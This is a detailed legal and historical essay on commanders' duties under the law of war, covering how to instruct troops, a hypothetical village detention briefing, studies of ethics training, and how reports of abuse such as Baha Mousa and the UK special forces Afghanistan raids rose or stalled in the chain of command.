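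The army then has to turn the rule into instructions. The ICRC's handbook does this in two steps, identifying first what a legal provision implies for operations, and then what the army must change in its doctrine, teaching, training, equipment or punishments. One of its examples is the rule that an army must evacuate prisoners from the fighting zone as soon as possible. To follow this rule, the army must decide who escorts the prisoners and how the fighting troops coordinate with the medics and the supply trucks. The lowest-ranking combat troops must therefore know what to do at the moment of capture, the army must staff collection points and rehearse using them, and every exercise must include prisoners.

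At squad level, instruction in the law is often reduced to a list short enough to memorise. American soldiers learn to search, silence, segregate and safeguard a prisoner, to speed him to the rear, and to tag him with the details of his capture. "Silence" means keeping prisoners from talking among themselves and planning an escape, but a soldier who has learned only the word may think that it permits a gag, so the sergeant has to teach the limits of each step along with the list.

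Commanders issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how troops may use force. These rules may be stricter than the law for political or tactical reasons, but they may never permit what the law forbids. Soldiers often carry them on a card. The ICRC's *Command responsibility* (2002), a lesson for officers, lists what else an operation order must contain: places and objects to avoid, exact details for evacuating the wounded and prisoners, arrangements for the dead of both sides, and any warnings to civilians. It also tells officers to beware of remarks made as jokes or bravado, since soldiers are quick to pick up on them.

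### Rehearsing, checking and repeating

Frédéric de Mulinen, a Swiss colonel, took charge of law of war courses in San Remo, Italy, in 1974. He decided that lectures on treaties were the wrong way to teach soldiers, so he built a two-week course around military exercises. Forty years later, *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command* (Corn, 2015) still makes the same argument. Geoffrey Corn, once the US Army's senior law of war adviser, writes that because soldiers learn battle tasks by doing them, they should learn the legal limits on each task at the same time. He doubts that the threat of prosecution can replace this training, because a soldier under extreme pressure may well put his immediate interests ahead of possible later punishment.

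Corn's best example is capture. Armies train soldiers to overcome their reluctance to kill, partly by having them shoot at faceless silhouettes. But the moment an enemy gives up, the law requires those same soldiers to treat him as a human being in their care. A slide stating this rule will not prepare soldiers to make that change in a second or two, but an exercise in which the "enemy" sometimes surrenders halfway through an assault might.

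Some claims for practical training are stronger than the evidence. The ICRC's handbook says that practical exercise lets participants retain nearly 90% of the content weeks later, but cites no study. Trainers have repeated similar round figures for decades with little supporting data. Corn's reasoning is a better basis for using exercises and is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements.

Commanders need to check that subordinates have understood their instruction, because giving it does not ensure awareness. Asking "any questions?" at the end of a briefing tests very little, since tired soldiers rarely have any. Many armies instead use the back-brief, in which a subordinate explains the task in his own words and the commander listens for mistakes. Recitation is also a weak check. Glendenning, a soldier who later wrote a thesis on military ethics, recalled that his team had six months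 of training for their mission, understood the legal framework and could recite the Army's Values and Standards. When in doubt, they were advised to "rely on your moral compass", but weeks of firefights may disturb a soldier's moral judgment.

Finally, the commander has to repeat the instruction. The ICRC's casebook says teaching must start in peacetime, as part of routine manoeuvres, so that the responses become automatic. But a soldier who learned the rules for an open battlefield in March may be running a checkpoint in June, and a third of his squad may be replacements. The ICRC's handbook says other priorities inevitably displace such long-term work in major combat, while DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on the governance of armed forces and police, argues that military education should not lose its value in wartime. Armies can reconcile the two by doing the long-term training in peacetime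 and keeping wartime repetition short, ideally a few minutes in every set of orders.

### A village and forty detainees

Suppose that two states that have joined the Protocol are at war, and a brigade orders a company of 120 soldiers to hold a captured village for three days. About 800 people still live there. Other units hand over forty detainees: thirty captured soldiers, three of them wounded, and ten people in civilian clothes, two of them women, whom patrols found near a weapons store. The captain puts them in the school and has an hour to prepare her orders. Her briefing would need to contain something like this:

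- Second Platoon guards the school, one squad at a time, in six-hour shifts. Nobody else goes in without the lieutenant's permission, whatever their rank or unit.
- You do not decide who is a soldier and who is a civilian. All forty get the treatment due to prisoners of war until brigade sorts out their status.
- Search everyone; a female soldier searches the women. Take weapons and military documents. Detainees keep their clothes, helmets, identity papers, watches, rings and photographs. Only an officer can order you to take money, and the owner gets a receipt.
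- The medic sees the wounded first. Detainees get water when they ask and food when we eat. The women sleep in the small classroom.
- You may ask for name, rank, date of birth and service number. Only trained interrogators whom I have cleared may ask anything else. No hoods, no forced postures, no keeping people awake, no matter who tells you it is allowed.
- If a detainee runs, shout the warning on your card, call the reserve squad and go after him. Shooting is the last resort, and always after a warning.
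- Some villagers may want revenge. Keep them out of the yard, and call me if a crowd gathers. Nobody photographs the detainees.
- No firing positions in or beside the school or the clinic. The mortars do not fire at either. If the village comes under attack, the detainees go into the cellar with their guards.
- Trucks take them to the rear at seven tomorrow morning, with a list of names.
- Report any injury, escape or ill-treatment to me at once. If I am the problem, go to battalion.

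After the instruction, the commander checks whether her soldiers have understood it. She asks a private what he would do first if he saw a detainee climbing out of a window at three in the morning. If he says he would reach for his rifle, she can correct him before he faces a real escape.

Suppose the commander says only, "Guard the detainees, and follow the law of war." She has said nothing wrong, and every soldier knows that he may not beat a prisoner to death. But at three in the morning a detainee is escaping through a window, and the guard has to decide whether he is a legitimate target. The guard probably remembers that fleeing enemy soldiers are. On the next shift, two men from an intelligence unit who outrank the squad leader ask him to keep six detainees standing until they come back. The squad leader assumes that they know the rules better than he does. In the morning, one private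 takes an old man's cash for safekeeping and loses it, and another lets in a villager who says that his brother is inside.

None of these guards meant to break the law. Each guessed the answer to a question that the captain could have foreseen. Any one-line instruction to a delegate leaves such gaps, including one from an AI agent to a sub-agent. The longer briefing takes perhaps fifteen minutes, and if the captain doubled its length, her soldiers would remember less of it. Something will also happen that is not on the list. "Treat them humanely" is a good sentence to end on because it covers what she forgot, but it cannot replace the other ten items.

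In September 2003 British soldiers in Basra, in southern Iraq, held a hotel receptionist named Baha Mousa and other detainees for about 36 hours, hooding them and forcing them into stress positions to prepare them for questioning. Mousa died with 93 injuries. A public inquiry under the retired judge William Gage reported in 2011 that the British government had banned these techniques in interrogation in 1972, but that the Ministry of Defence had largely lost knowledge of the ban. Soldiers' training covered humane treatment of prisoners in general terms but did not specifically teach that hooding and stress positions were forbidden. The division's senior lawyer had protested against hooding in spring 2003, and an order in May told units not to cover prisoners' faces, but nobody made sure that the units arriving in the summer acted on it.

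Better instruction would probably have stopped the hooding, but it is less likely to have stopped the beating, which was recognizable as a crime without legal advice.

### Whether instruction changes conduct

Commanders and lawyers long assumed that soldiers who know the law will mostly obey it. Bates (2018), in *Solving the conundrum between military training, prevention and compliance*, writes that this link is now in doubt, because research suggests that military culture, ways of talking about the enemy and soldiers' ability to switch off their moral judgement may explain violations better than ignorance does. The ICRC says in its handbook that practically all armed forces commit violations, including those with the most sophisticated training, and that the main problem is turning knowledge into behaviour.

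Some of the best figures come from the American war in Iraq. General George Casey, the commander there, requested an assessment of the ethical climate in 2006, according to the US military paper *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*. That June the Pentagon announced extra ethics training, with lessons in "core warrior values", for all its personnel in Iraq (Robinson 2007, *Ethics Training and Development in the Military*). That autumn the Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which normally studied stress and suicide, asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines about ethics in an anonymous survey.

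Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Most had received ethics training, yet 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Those who had seen heavy combat, were very angry or showed signs of mental illness were up to twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants.

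The survey shows that many soldiers had received instruction that did not give them what they needed. It cannot show what effect instruction has, because it surveyed soldiers only once, relied on what they chose to admit, and concentrated on units that had seen a lot of fighting. It recommended teaching the Soldier's Rules, including how to report a violation, through scenarios from Iraq.

An infantry brigade then tried something similar. In December 2007 and January 2008, about halfway through a 15-month tour, its leaders ran sessions for their own soldiers. According to the medical news site MDedge, the sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and were built around clips from popular films that showed dilemmas involving non-combatants. Three months later, the researchers invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers from the brigade of about 3,500 to fill in an anonymous survey, and 421 did. The researchers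 compared these answers with those of 397 soldiers from the same brigade surveyed before the training.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports results that look impressive. The share of soldiers who admitted needless damage to private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%, and 97% said the training made clear how to behave towards non-combatants.

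The study had no comparison group that went without the training, and violence in Iraq was falling in those months. Warner and colleagues also found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical conduct better than anything else they measured, including post-traumatic stress disorder, so the fall in violence could explain part of the drop in such conduct. It less easily explains why more soldiers were willing to report a comrade, but they may have given the answer their own officers had just told them was right. The training, a short session led by the unit's own leaders in the middle of a war, probably helped somewhat, though four soldiers in ten still would not say afterwards that they would report a comrade.

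A division could run a stronger test at little cost by training half its companies now and the rest three months later, then comparing the two groups' survey answers and the complaints and compensation claims from civilians. No army appears to have published such a test as of 2026. The ICRC's June 2026 fact sheet recommends putting the law into manuals, exercises and rules of engagement but includes no data on results.

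The ICRC's own research covers more wars but measures less. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, draws on a survey of combatants in Bosnia, Colombia, Congo-Brazzaville and Georgia and on the psychology of obedience and conformity. It finds that fighters mostly accepted humanitarian principles in the abstract, but broke them when the group or its leaders expected it, or when they had come to see the enemy as less than human and their own acts as justified revenge. It concludes that the ICRC should spend less effort on persuading fighters to hold the right values, and more on training, strict orders and effective punishment.

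Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn partly reversed that advice in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), which drew on research into the Australian and Philippine armies and armed groups in Colombia, Mali and South Sudan. They found that teaching the law together with the values behind it influenced fighters more than teaching the law alone. In regular armies, the effect of training depended on its intensity, the trainer's credibility and whether soldiers had practised under stress. They also stressed informal influences, such as hazing, songs and what older soldiers tell new ones. Both studies rest largely on attitudes and interviews, so they can't show how many violations a given course prevents. They are more useful for explaining why a course might fail.

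In November 2020 an official Australian inquiry into the country's special forces in Afghanistan reported credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, and that none of the killings resulted from a decision made under pressure in battle. These soldiers were among the most thoroughly trained in the world. More classes on who counts as a civilian would hardly have helped, because they already knew. Instruction probably helps most in cases like the open window and the borrowed detainees, where a soldier is willing to comply but does not know how.

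### Punishing a failure to instruct

Failing to teach soldiers the law is not in itself a crime under international law. Article 87(2) addresses states, no list of grave breaches includes this failure, and command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. An ICTY trial chamber took a similar view in 2005 in the case of Sefer Halilović, a senior Bosnian army officer. It treated keeping order and teaching the law as part of a commander's general duty to prevent crimes, and said that neglecting this duty does not necessarily lead to criminal responsibility.

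National law can punish the failure to instruct itself. An American officer who fails to train her troops as regulations require can face a court martial for dereliction of duty. British law makes it an offence to neglect a duty or perform it negligently, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. In 1991, two decades before joining the Protocol, the Philippines ordered its armed forces and police to make the Geneva Conventions part of regular instruction "in all levels of command/office", according to the ICRC's collection *Practice Relating to Rule 142*.

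The clearest example of punishment is from Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where American guards abused detainees in 2003. Major General Antonio Taguba investigated and recommended a reprimand for Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, whose military police brigade ran the prison, partly because she had failed to ensure that her soldiers knew, understood and followed the protections of the Third Geneva Convention. The Army relieved her of command, and in 2005 President George W. Bush reduced her to colonel. The Army announced at the same time that nothing she did or failed to do had specifically contributed to the abuse. It disciplined her for performing her duties poorly and did not hold her responsible for the crimes.

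The duty is harder to enforce in court. British prosecutors charged Colonel Jorge Mendonça, who commanded the battalion that held Baha Mousa, with negligently performing his duty to see that his men did not ill-treat detainees. The judge ended the case against him in February 2007, after evidence that brigade staff had approved the "conditioning" of detainees before questioning. It is difficult to convict an officer for passing on bad instruction from his superiors.

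### Legal advisers since 2025

Commanders rely on lawyers to tell them what to teach, so a change of legal advisers can affect squad briefings within a few months. In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, and sought a new one for the Navy, where the post was already vacant. He said he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not act as roadblocks. In September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the justice department to serve as temporary immigration judges, and told generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement".

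The dismissals do not breach article 82. The United States accepts the article but has not joined the Protocol, and the text requires only that legal advisers be available, not that they be independent. States also differ on whom advisers answer to. The ICRC describes two options. The adviser can serve only under the local commander, or he can also answer to the defence ministry's legal department. The second option is meant to protect a lawyer who has to tell his commander no, but it protects him much less if the pressure comes from the ministry itself. A US statute also forbids defence department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that military lawyers give to commanders, but it does not stop a president or a secretary from replacing the most senior lawyers.

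Hegseth's supporters can fairly say that civilian leaders are entitled to choose their senior advisers, that lawyers advise and commanders decide, and that rules of engagement stricter than the law are a policy choice a new government may reverse. The worry is the effect on lower ranks. A brigade lawyer who has watched two generals lose their posts may soften her advice on what to put in the training plan, or not offer it. A sergeant who hears the secretary call the rules stupid may conclude that the ones on his card are optional. The ICRC's lesson for officers describes this danger of careless remarks, and the secretary's remarks can reach the whole armed forces. No public evidence yet shows whether American units teach the law of war less, or worse, than they did in 2024.

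A commander has the same duty whether or not a legal adviser is available. The ICRC's *Legal advisers in armed forces* states that the lack of an adviser cannot justify a violation by any party to a conflict. If the captain in the village calls brigade and learns that its lawyer is hearing immigration cases in Texas, she still has to brief the guards before dark.

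## Getting reports from below and passing them up

After instructing her soldiers, a commander learns whether they complied only from the information that reaches her. If a guard hits a detainee while the captain in the village is asleep, by morning she may know all about it, nothing, or only that one man is limping on his way to the truck. Her liability under article 86(2) depends on the information she has, and she can report a breach to the competent authorities only if somebody has told her about it.

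### What counts as information

Article 86(2) is easiest to apply to a superior who knew of a breach and did nothing. Accused officers usually say that they did not know, so the dispute becomes whether they "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing a breach or about to commit one. This wording leaves open how specific the information must be and whether a commander may simply wait for it.

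The leading answer comes from the ICTY's Čelebići case. In 1992 Bosnian government forces held Serb prisoners at a camp in Čelebići, a village in central Bosnia, where guards killed, tortured and raped some of them. The trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, as the guards' superior, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a local coordinator, because he had no authority over the camp. On appeal the prosecutors argued that a superior should also be liable if he lacked information only because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it.

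In February 2001 the appeals judges rejected this. They read the phrase "had reason to know" in the ICTY's statute in line with article 86(2), and held that customary law contained no general duty to know that would make a superior guilty of his subordinates' crimes merely because he had failed to inform himself. Information that put him on notice had to be available to him.

The judges then set quite a low threshold for notice. The information can be oral, and it need not be a formal report or identify a particular crime. A commander who has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or that they were drinking before a mission, may already have enough. He need not have read the information, provided it was in his possession. The 1987 Commentary gives a similar list, which includes the tactical situation, the troops' level of training and their character.

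Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose troops shelled the old town of Dubrovnik in December 1991. His trial judges required proof that he had seen a strong likelihood of unlawful shelling. In 2008 the appeals judges ruled that this was too strict, and that information alarming enough to justify further inquiry was sufficient. A commander therefore has no duty under criminal law to look for breaches until something points to one, but then she must inquire, as the captain must ask the limping detainee how he hurt his leg.

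### The case for a stricter reading

Under Čelebići, a captain who told her platoon leaders to keep their problems to themselves might be safer than a colleague who asked for reports and misjudged one, because no report would have reached her. Some post-war judges would not have accepted this. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying German generals for crimes in the Balkans, held that a commander who fails to require and obtain complete information cannot plead his own dereliction as a defence. Article 87 also supports expecting commanders to seek information, since they cannot prevent breaches without finding out what their troops are doing. The treaty that set up the ICC returned to a "should have known" standard for military commanders.

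The text and its history support the Čelebići judges, since the conference took "should have known" out of the draft. Principle also supports their narrower rule, because a conviction for failing to prevent murder is a very heavy penalty for poor administration. The difference between the two rules is also smaller than it looks. In the case of the Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the ICTY's appeals judges said in 2004 that a superior who deliberately refrains from finding out can be guilty, but one who negligently fails to find out cannot. That should cover the officer who forbids reports, if prosecutors can prove why he did it.

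The Čelebići ruling does not cover an officer who was too lazy or disorganised to set up a way for reports to reach him. National law can punish him for neglect of duty, even when no subordinate has committed a crime. A manual that merely repeated Čelebići would be bad guidance for officers, because the ruling settles only when a superior shares the guilt for a subordinate's crime, and an army should expect far more of its officers than avoiding that guilt.

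### Two sets of reporting rules

The conference dropped the American clause that would have made commanders set up reporting procedures, so states have had to set up their own. The United States and Britain designed theirs differently. The American procedures are in Directive 2311.01, on the Department of Defense's law of war programme, which the department reissued in July 2020. The British duty is in section 113 of the Armed Forces Act 2006.

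| Question | American directive | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Credible information about a potential war crime or other violation of the law of war | An allegation or circumstances that would indicate to a reasonable person that a listed serious offence has or may have taken place |
| Who must report? | All personnel, including civilian employees and contractors who accompany the forces | The commanding officer |
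| How fast? | Immediately, by the quickest means available | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| To whom? | The chain of command, though military police, military lawyers and inspectors general also accept reports | The service police |

The American rule requires soldiers to report suspected violations no matter who committed them, including allies and the enemy. A unit commander doesn't have to decide that a violation occurred, only that the information merits further review. But he does decide whether the information is credible, based partly on how reliable the source is, so he may not pass on a villager's complaint against a popular sergeant.

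As written, the British test is hard to evade. It covers bare allegations, it depends on what a reasonable person would think rather than what the commander thinks, and the commander must report directly to the police and does not need a superior's permission. Its weakness is that the duty falls on one officer. If the commanding officer decides that the circumstances do not meet the test, section 113 does not require anyone else to overrule him.

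### A reporting system for one company

The captain's own system can be simple. It starts with a list of what her soldiers must report, which should consist of things they can see. She can tell them to report every injury, every shot, every complaint by a detainee and every time the count is wrong. If she told them to "report breaches of the Third Convention", a tired private would have to reach a legal conclusion about his friend. The Third Convention itself takes this approach to the worst cases. Under article 121, the state holding prisoners of war must open an official inquiry into every death or serious injury of a prisoner that a guard, another prisoner or anyone else caused or may have caused, and into every death from an unknown cause, even if nobody suspects a crime.

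So the duty to report has to apply to everyone who might see something. In the village this includes the medic, who sees bruises that the guards do not mention, the interpreter and the truck drivers. The first report should come by radio within minutes, and a written one should follow by the end of the shift. Speed matters because the victim and most of the witnesses leave at seven in the morning.

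Each soldier also needs someone other than their immediate superior to report to. The captain told them to go to battalion if she was the problem, but a private will not do that without a name and a radio frequency. The usual choices are the military police, the legal adviser and the chaplain. The Canadian forces' code of conduct obliges soldiers to report breaches and take steps to stop them, and it does not limit them to reporting to their immediate superior.

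The company commander also needs a numbered log that records the time of each report, who made it, who received it and what they did. A copy should leave the company every day so that nobody can later alter an entry unnoticed. Somebody outside the company should read the entries together once a week, because a month of reports may show a pattern even when no single report looks alarming. She should also tell the soldier who reported what came of it, or he probably won't report the next time.

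### Passing reports up

The duty to report in article 87(1) covers breaches of any gravity, but the words "where necessary" leave some room to deal with small ones without reporting them up. If a guard withholds a prisoner's letters, the captain can order him to hand them over, punish him if she has the disciplinary powers, and write it in the log. She is a competent authority for a breach of that size. She would need to report a beating or a theft by several guards, because she may lack the power to punish it adequately and the same thing may be happening elsewhere. A suspected grave breach has to reach someone who can open a criminal case, since the state must either try the suspect or extradite him.

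So an internal report suffices when the person who receives it has both the power and the will to act on it. In the 2010 case of Ljube Boškoski, a former Macedonian interior minister, the ICTY's appeals judges similarly accepted that a superior can meet the duty to punish by reporting to the competent authorities, provided that the report is likely to trigger an investigation. A report does not count if the superior knows that the authorities are not functioning or that the investigation will be a sham.

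A commander whose next superior is implicated is in this position. On 16 March 1968 an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam and reported it through his aviation unit. The report reached the brigade commander and the division's headquarters. The brigade commander, who the day before the operation had urged the officers to be aggressive, investigated the report himself and concluded that about twenty civilians had died by accident, when several hundred had been killed. Officials in Washington learned of the massacre a year later from a letter by a former soldier, Ronald Ridenhour.

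A commander who suspects her colonel of a breach can report him under Article 87 because it requires reports to go to "competent authorities" rather than to the next superior. She should report in writing to the nearest authority he doesn't control, usually the military police or his own superior, and keep a copy. The article does not protect her from retaliation by the colonel.

### What headquarters learned about the Afghan raids

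The best current example of failures both to get reports from below and to pass them up comes from British special forces. Between 2010 and 2013, they carried out night raids in Afghanistan to arrest suspected Taliban, and allegedly killed men who were unarmed or already in custody. A public inquiry is now examining the raids. The Protocol did not govern them, because the war against the Taliban was by then not a war between states, but section 113 of the Armed Forces Act applied. The fullest public account of the reporting is *N1466 Witness Statement*, which a senior officer known by that cipher signed in March 2024. He ran operations at special forces headquarters in London in 2010 and 2011.

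Raiding units wrote a report after each operation, and the reports went through a headquarters in Afghanistan to London. In February 2011 N1466 noticed from the reports that some units had killed many more people than they had recovered weapons. In one raid on 7 February, nine people were killed and three weapons recovered. He also noticed that soldiers were taking detainees back into buildings to help with searches, then shooting them because, according to the reports, the detainees had reached for a gun or a grenade. British troops had used this search method for at least a year and a half without such deaths. N1466 knew of no British casualty in these operations. He found it hard to believe that men who had surrendered, and who expected to go free after 96 hours, would attack a unit that surrounded them.

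The director of special forces heard the figures of nine and three at a briefing in mid-February, with N1466 beside him. According to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*, the director told N1466 to telephone the commander in Afghanistan, who said he would look into it. Nobody wrote anything down or set a deadline. Headquarters staff then became so busy with another crisis that some slept there on camp beds.

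On 1 April the commander of another special forces regiment told N1466 that one of his officers had heard that members of the raiding unit had apparently admitted to a policy of killing men of fighting age whether or not they posed a threat. The two agreed to write to the director separately, so that both warnings would be waiting when he returned from Afghanistan. The other commander's memorandum is dated 5 April, and the legal commentator David Allen Green has called it perhaps the most important document the inquiry has disclosed. N1466 wrote on 7 April that the matter deserved deeper investigation, "at worst case to put a stop to criminal behaviour".

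Meanwhile N1466 had asked two of his staff to go through the unit's reports since December. In about three days they found ten or eleven suspect operations, and N1466 remembers discussing with them whether soldiers had carried pistols and grenades to plant on the bodies. The officer who did the analysis ended his email by saying "we are getting some things wrong right now". His colleague forwarded the email to the headquarters lawyer, commenting that it probably needed a bit of balance. The colleague then rewrote it for N1466 without that sentence.

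The lawyer's advice arrived at 17:53 that evening. He accepted that the cases, taken together, might lead a reasonable person to think offences had taken place, which is almost word for word the test in section 113. He then considered whether the search method was flawed. N1466 could not see how implausible reports proved a problem with the method.

The next morning N1466, the lawyer and a senior civil servant went to see the director. N1466 presented the figures and said that there was a problem in Afghanistan. He thought it was the lawyer's job to say that the director should call the military police, so he did not say it, and neither did the lawyer. Nobody took a note. According to N1466, the director ordered a review of the search method and dictated the review's terms. The commander in Afghanistan, whose units the review concerned, carried it out with help from the officer who had rewritten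 the email.

None of the information went to the military police. N1466 returned to special forces headquarters in 2014 and concluded that the killings had continued at least into 2013. In January 2015 he went to the head of the army's police himself.

This is one officer's account, given more than a decade later, and he admits that some details are hazy. He believes the director knew what was happening but says he has no direct evidence. The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N2252's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2* is more favourable to the director. N2252, the chief of staff, admired him and thought he welcomed challenge from people who had their facts straight. N2252 had believed at the time that the deaths were lawful self-defence, and said he had never heard talk of planted weapons.

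However, the account does not depend much on what the director was thinking. By 8 April he had a written allegation from another commander and a table of suspicious deaths. Under the Čelebići test, this would easily be enough to call for further inquiry, and it would almost certainly meet the threshold in section 113. The headquarters also knew how to refer a case, since an incident in September 2010 had already led to a military police investigation. If the allegations are true, reports from below did reach the top, though late and somewhat softened, and the failure was in not passing them on.

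### The inquiry in late 2026

The Ministry of Defence announced the inquiry, led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, on 15 December 2022 in *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by UK Special Forces*. The inquiry covers the raids from mid-2010 to mid-2013 and whether later investigations of them were adequate. It had published no findings by early December 2026.

The autumn hearings dealt with the military police. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that Operation Northmoor, which began in March 2014, examined 675 allegations about British forces in Afghanistan and closed in July 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution. The ministry has accepted that Northmoor should have started earlier. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable who is reviewing it for the inquiry, has provisionally called its closure "inappropriate and premature", because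 investigators were still interviewing Afghan witnesses. He had a higher opinion of Operation Cestro, a separate investigation into the shooting of a 12-year-old boy and three teenagers in Helmand in October 2012. Cestro referred three soldiers to prosecutors, who decided in 2015 that there was not enough evidence.

One investigator has gone further than Pughsley and alleges that senior officers obstructed the police and kept important evidence from them, according to Iain Overton's *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (2026). Overton directs the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, which has pressed for accountability over the raids. His *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026) reports that most of the SAS personnel approached refused to answer questions, though investigators have found 10,000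 photographs from the raids. The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (2026) describes a scientific programme that will compare such photographs with the units' written reports. This may be the best chance to test whether the reports that headquarters received were true.

In September the ministry disclosed that it had found another 97 million files, about 1,200 of which it thinks may be relevant. Barker (2026) wrote in *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* that the inquiry's outcome could still be years away. The inquiry had cost £58 million by then, according to Overton's *£58m and counting* (2026). A former senior officer is also challenging his exclusion from the most secret hearings. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* reports that the High Court has refused him wider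 disclosure, but the main challenge is still to be heard.

### Why reports fail

N1466 knew the law and held a senior post, but he took almost four years to report his suspicions of murder to the police. He had grown up in a small community where everybody knew everybody, and he expected colleagues to shut him out. He also feared for his promotion, and told the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan that a few changed words in an annual appraisal could stop an officer from rising further. British whistleblowing law does not cover members of the armed forces, so it would not have helped him.

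Loyalty also affects how people read reports. N2252 described an ethos in which officers assume that a soldier's statement about a shooting is true, because the special forces throw out anyone whose integrity is in doubt. According to the Morning Star's *SAS troops accused of war crimes were not referred to military police*, he said headquarters had made no referral because an investigation could disrupt operations and damage morale, and because some of the evidence came from a rival regiment. Commanders should care about morale and be wary of malicious rumours, but the police are better placed than a headquarters to find out whether a rumour is malicious.

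Junior soldiers feel the same pressures. In the 2006 American survey of troops in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

The third cause, which is probably easier to fix, is that staff may not class a death as something to report. From September 2010 the London headquarters kept a tracker of "incidents", but N1466 said that it was very difficult to define one. An allegation that soldiers had stolen money during a raid would go on the tracker, but a death during a raid would not automatically go on it, because there were so many. The category that staff watched most closely therefore left out most of the events that mattered. Similarly, after US Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in November 2005, officers at several levels knew that many civilians had died but did not ask for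 an investigation. Major General Eldon Bargewell, who examined the reporting for the army, found that commanders had come to treat civilian deaths as routine.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The easiest remedy is to compare figures across reports. Two officers took three days to find a pattern that months of weekly reading had not revealed, and N1466 said that on single cases people naturally give their own side the benefit of the doubt. An army could automate the comparison and refer to the police every death of a detainee and every raid in which the dead outnumber the weapons found by a fixed margin. This proposal rests on one example, and units that know the threshold could fake the figures, as these units may have done. It would still take the decision to refer a case away from people who have reasons not to refer it.

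There is better evidence that soldiers' willingness to report is linked to how their leaders behave. Sean Hannah and colleagues, in *Joint Influences of Individual and Work Unit Abusive Supervision on Ethical Intentions and Behaviors* (2013), surveyed more than 2,500 American soldiers. They found that those with abusive superiors showed less moral courage, and that soldiers with less moral courage were less willing to report others' wrongdoing. Such surveys can't prove that the superiors caused this reluctance. Warner's study of the brigade in Iraq, where more soldiers were willing to report a comrade after the training, suggests that leaders can at least change what soldiers say they would do. N1466 recalled the director saying that he led by intimidation, and described the headquarters staff as timid.

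Evidence about reporting channels comes mostly from business. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), studied over a thousand American companies and found that companies whose staff used internal hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. If this carries over to armies, a brigade commander should worry most about the unit that never reports anything. Armies can borrow less from aviation. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA can escape penalties, but the scheme excludes crimes, and an army that offered immunity for reporting one's own war crimes would breach its duty to prosecute them.

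Reporting works only if independent police can investigate, but independent police are not enough. In July 2011, three months after the meeting in London, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Al-Skeini that Britain had not properly investigated civilian deaths in Iraq, partly because commanding officers had generally decided whether to call in the military police's investigators. By then the Armed Forces Act had removed most of that discretion for serious offences, and since December 2022 a separate Defence Serious Crime Unit has handled such cases for all three services. The unit can investigate on its own initiative, but in practice it will often depend on someone like N1466 to report a suspected crime.

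## Preventing, stopping and punishing breaches

A commander who receives a report of a breach has to act on it, but article 87(3) does not list the steps to take. Courts have worked them out case by case, mostly by asking what an accused officer left undone. The ICTY's trial judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović, Amir Kubura* (2006) sets them out in the most detail. The judges drew on earlier cases, including the trial of Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik, where the judges had drawn on trials held after the Second World War.

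| Moment | Measures that courts have looked for |
|---|---|
| Before any warning | A working disciplinary system, instruction in the law, reminders before an operation about the acts to avoid, and some way of monitoring the troops |
| On a warning | An inquiry, orders aimed at the expected crime, protest or criticism, discipline, and a demand that higher authority act at once |
| While a breach is going on | An order to stop, a check that the troops obey it, removal of the suspects or the victims, and force if nothing else works |
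| Afterwards | Securing the scene and the evidence, an effective investigation, disciplinary punishment, and referral to a prosecutor |

### How much is enough

The "feasible measures" that article 86(2) demands are those that are practicable at the time and within the superior's power.

The ICTY's statute used a different phrase, "necessary and reasonable measures". The tribunal's appeals judges defined the two adjectives in October 2007, in the case of Sefer Halilović. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces the passage in *General v. specific obligations*. Measures are necessary if they are appropriate for carrying out the duty and show that the superior "genuinely tried to prevent or punish". They are reasonable if they fall within his material powers.

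In law, a measure can be "necessary" even if it fails, because judges look at whether the superior made a real attempt to prevent, stop or punish the breach. "Reasonable" limits what the superior must do, since the law does not oblige anyone to do the impossible.

A superior's "material powers" are what he could in fact do, whatever his formal authority. An officer with no legal right to arrest soldiers from another unit may still have to stop them if they would obey him. National law is useful evidence of a superior's powers, and judges have used it against defendants. In the Blaškić case, the judges relied on the Bosnian Croat army's own disciplinary rules, which required a commander to seal off the scene of a crime and preserve the evidence.

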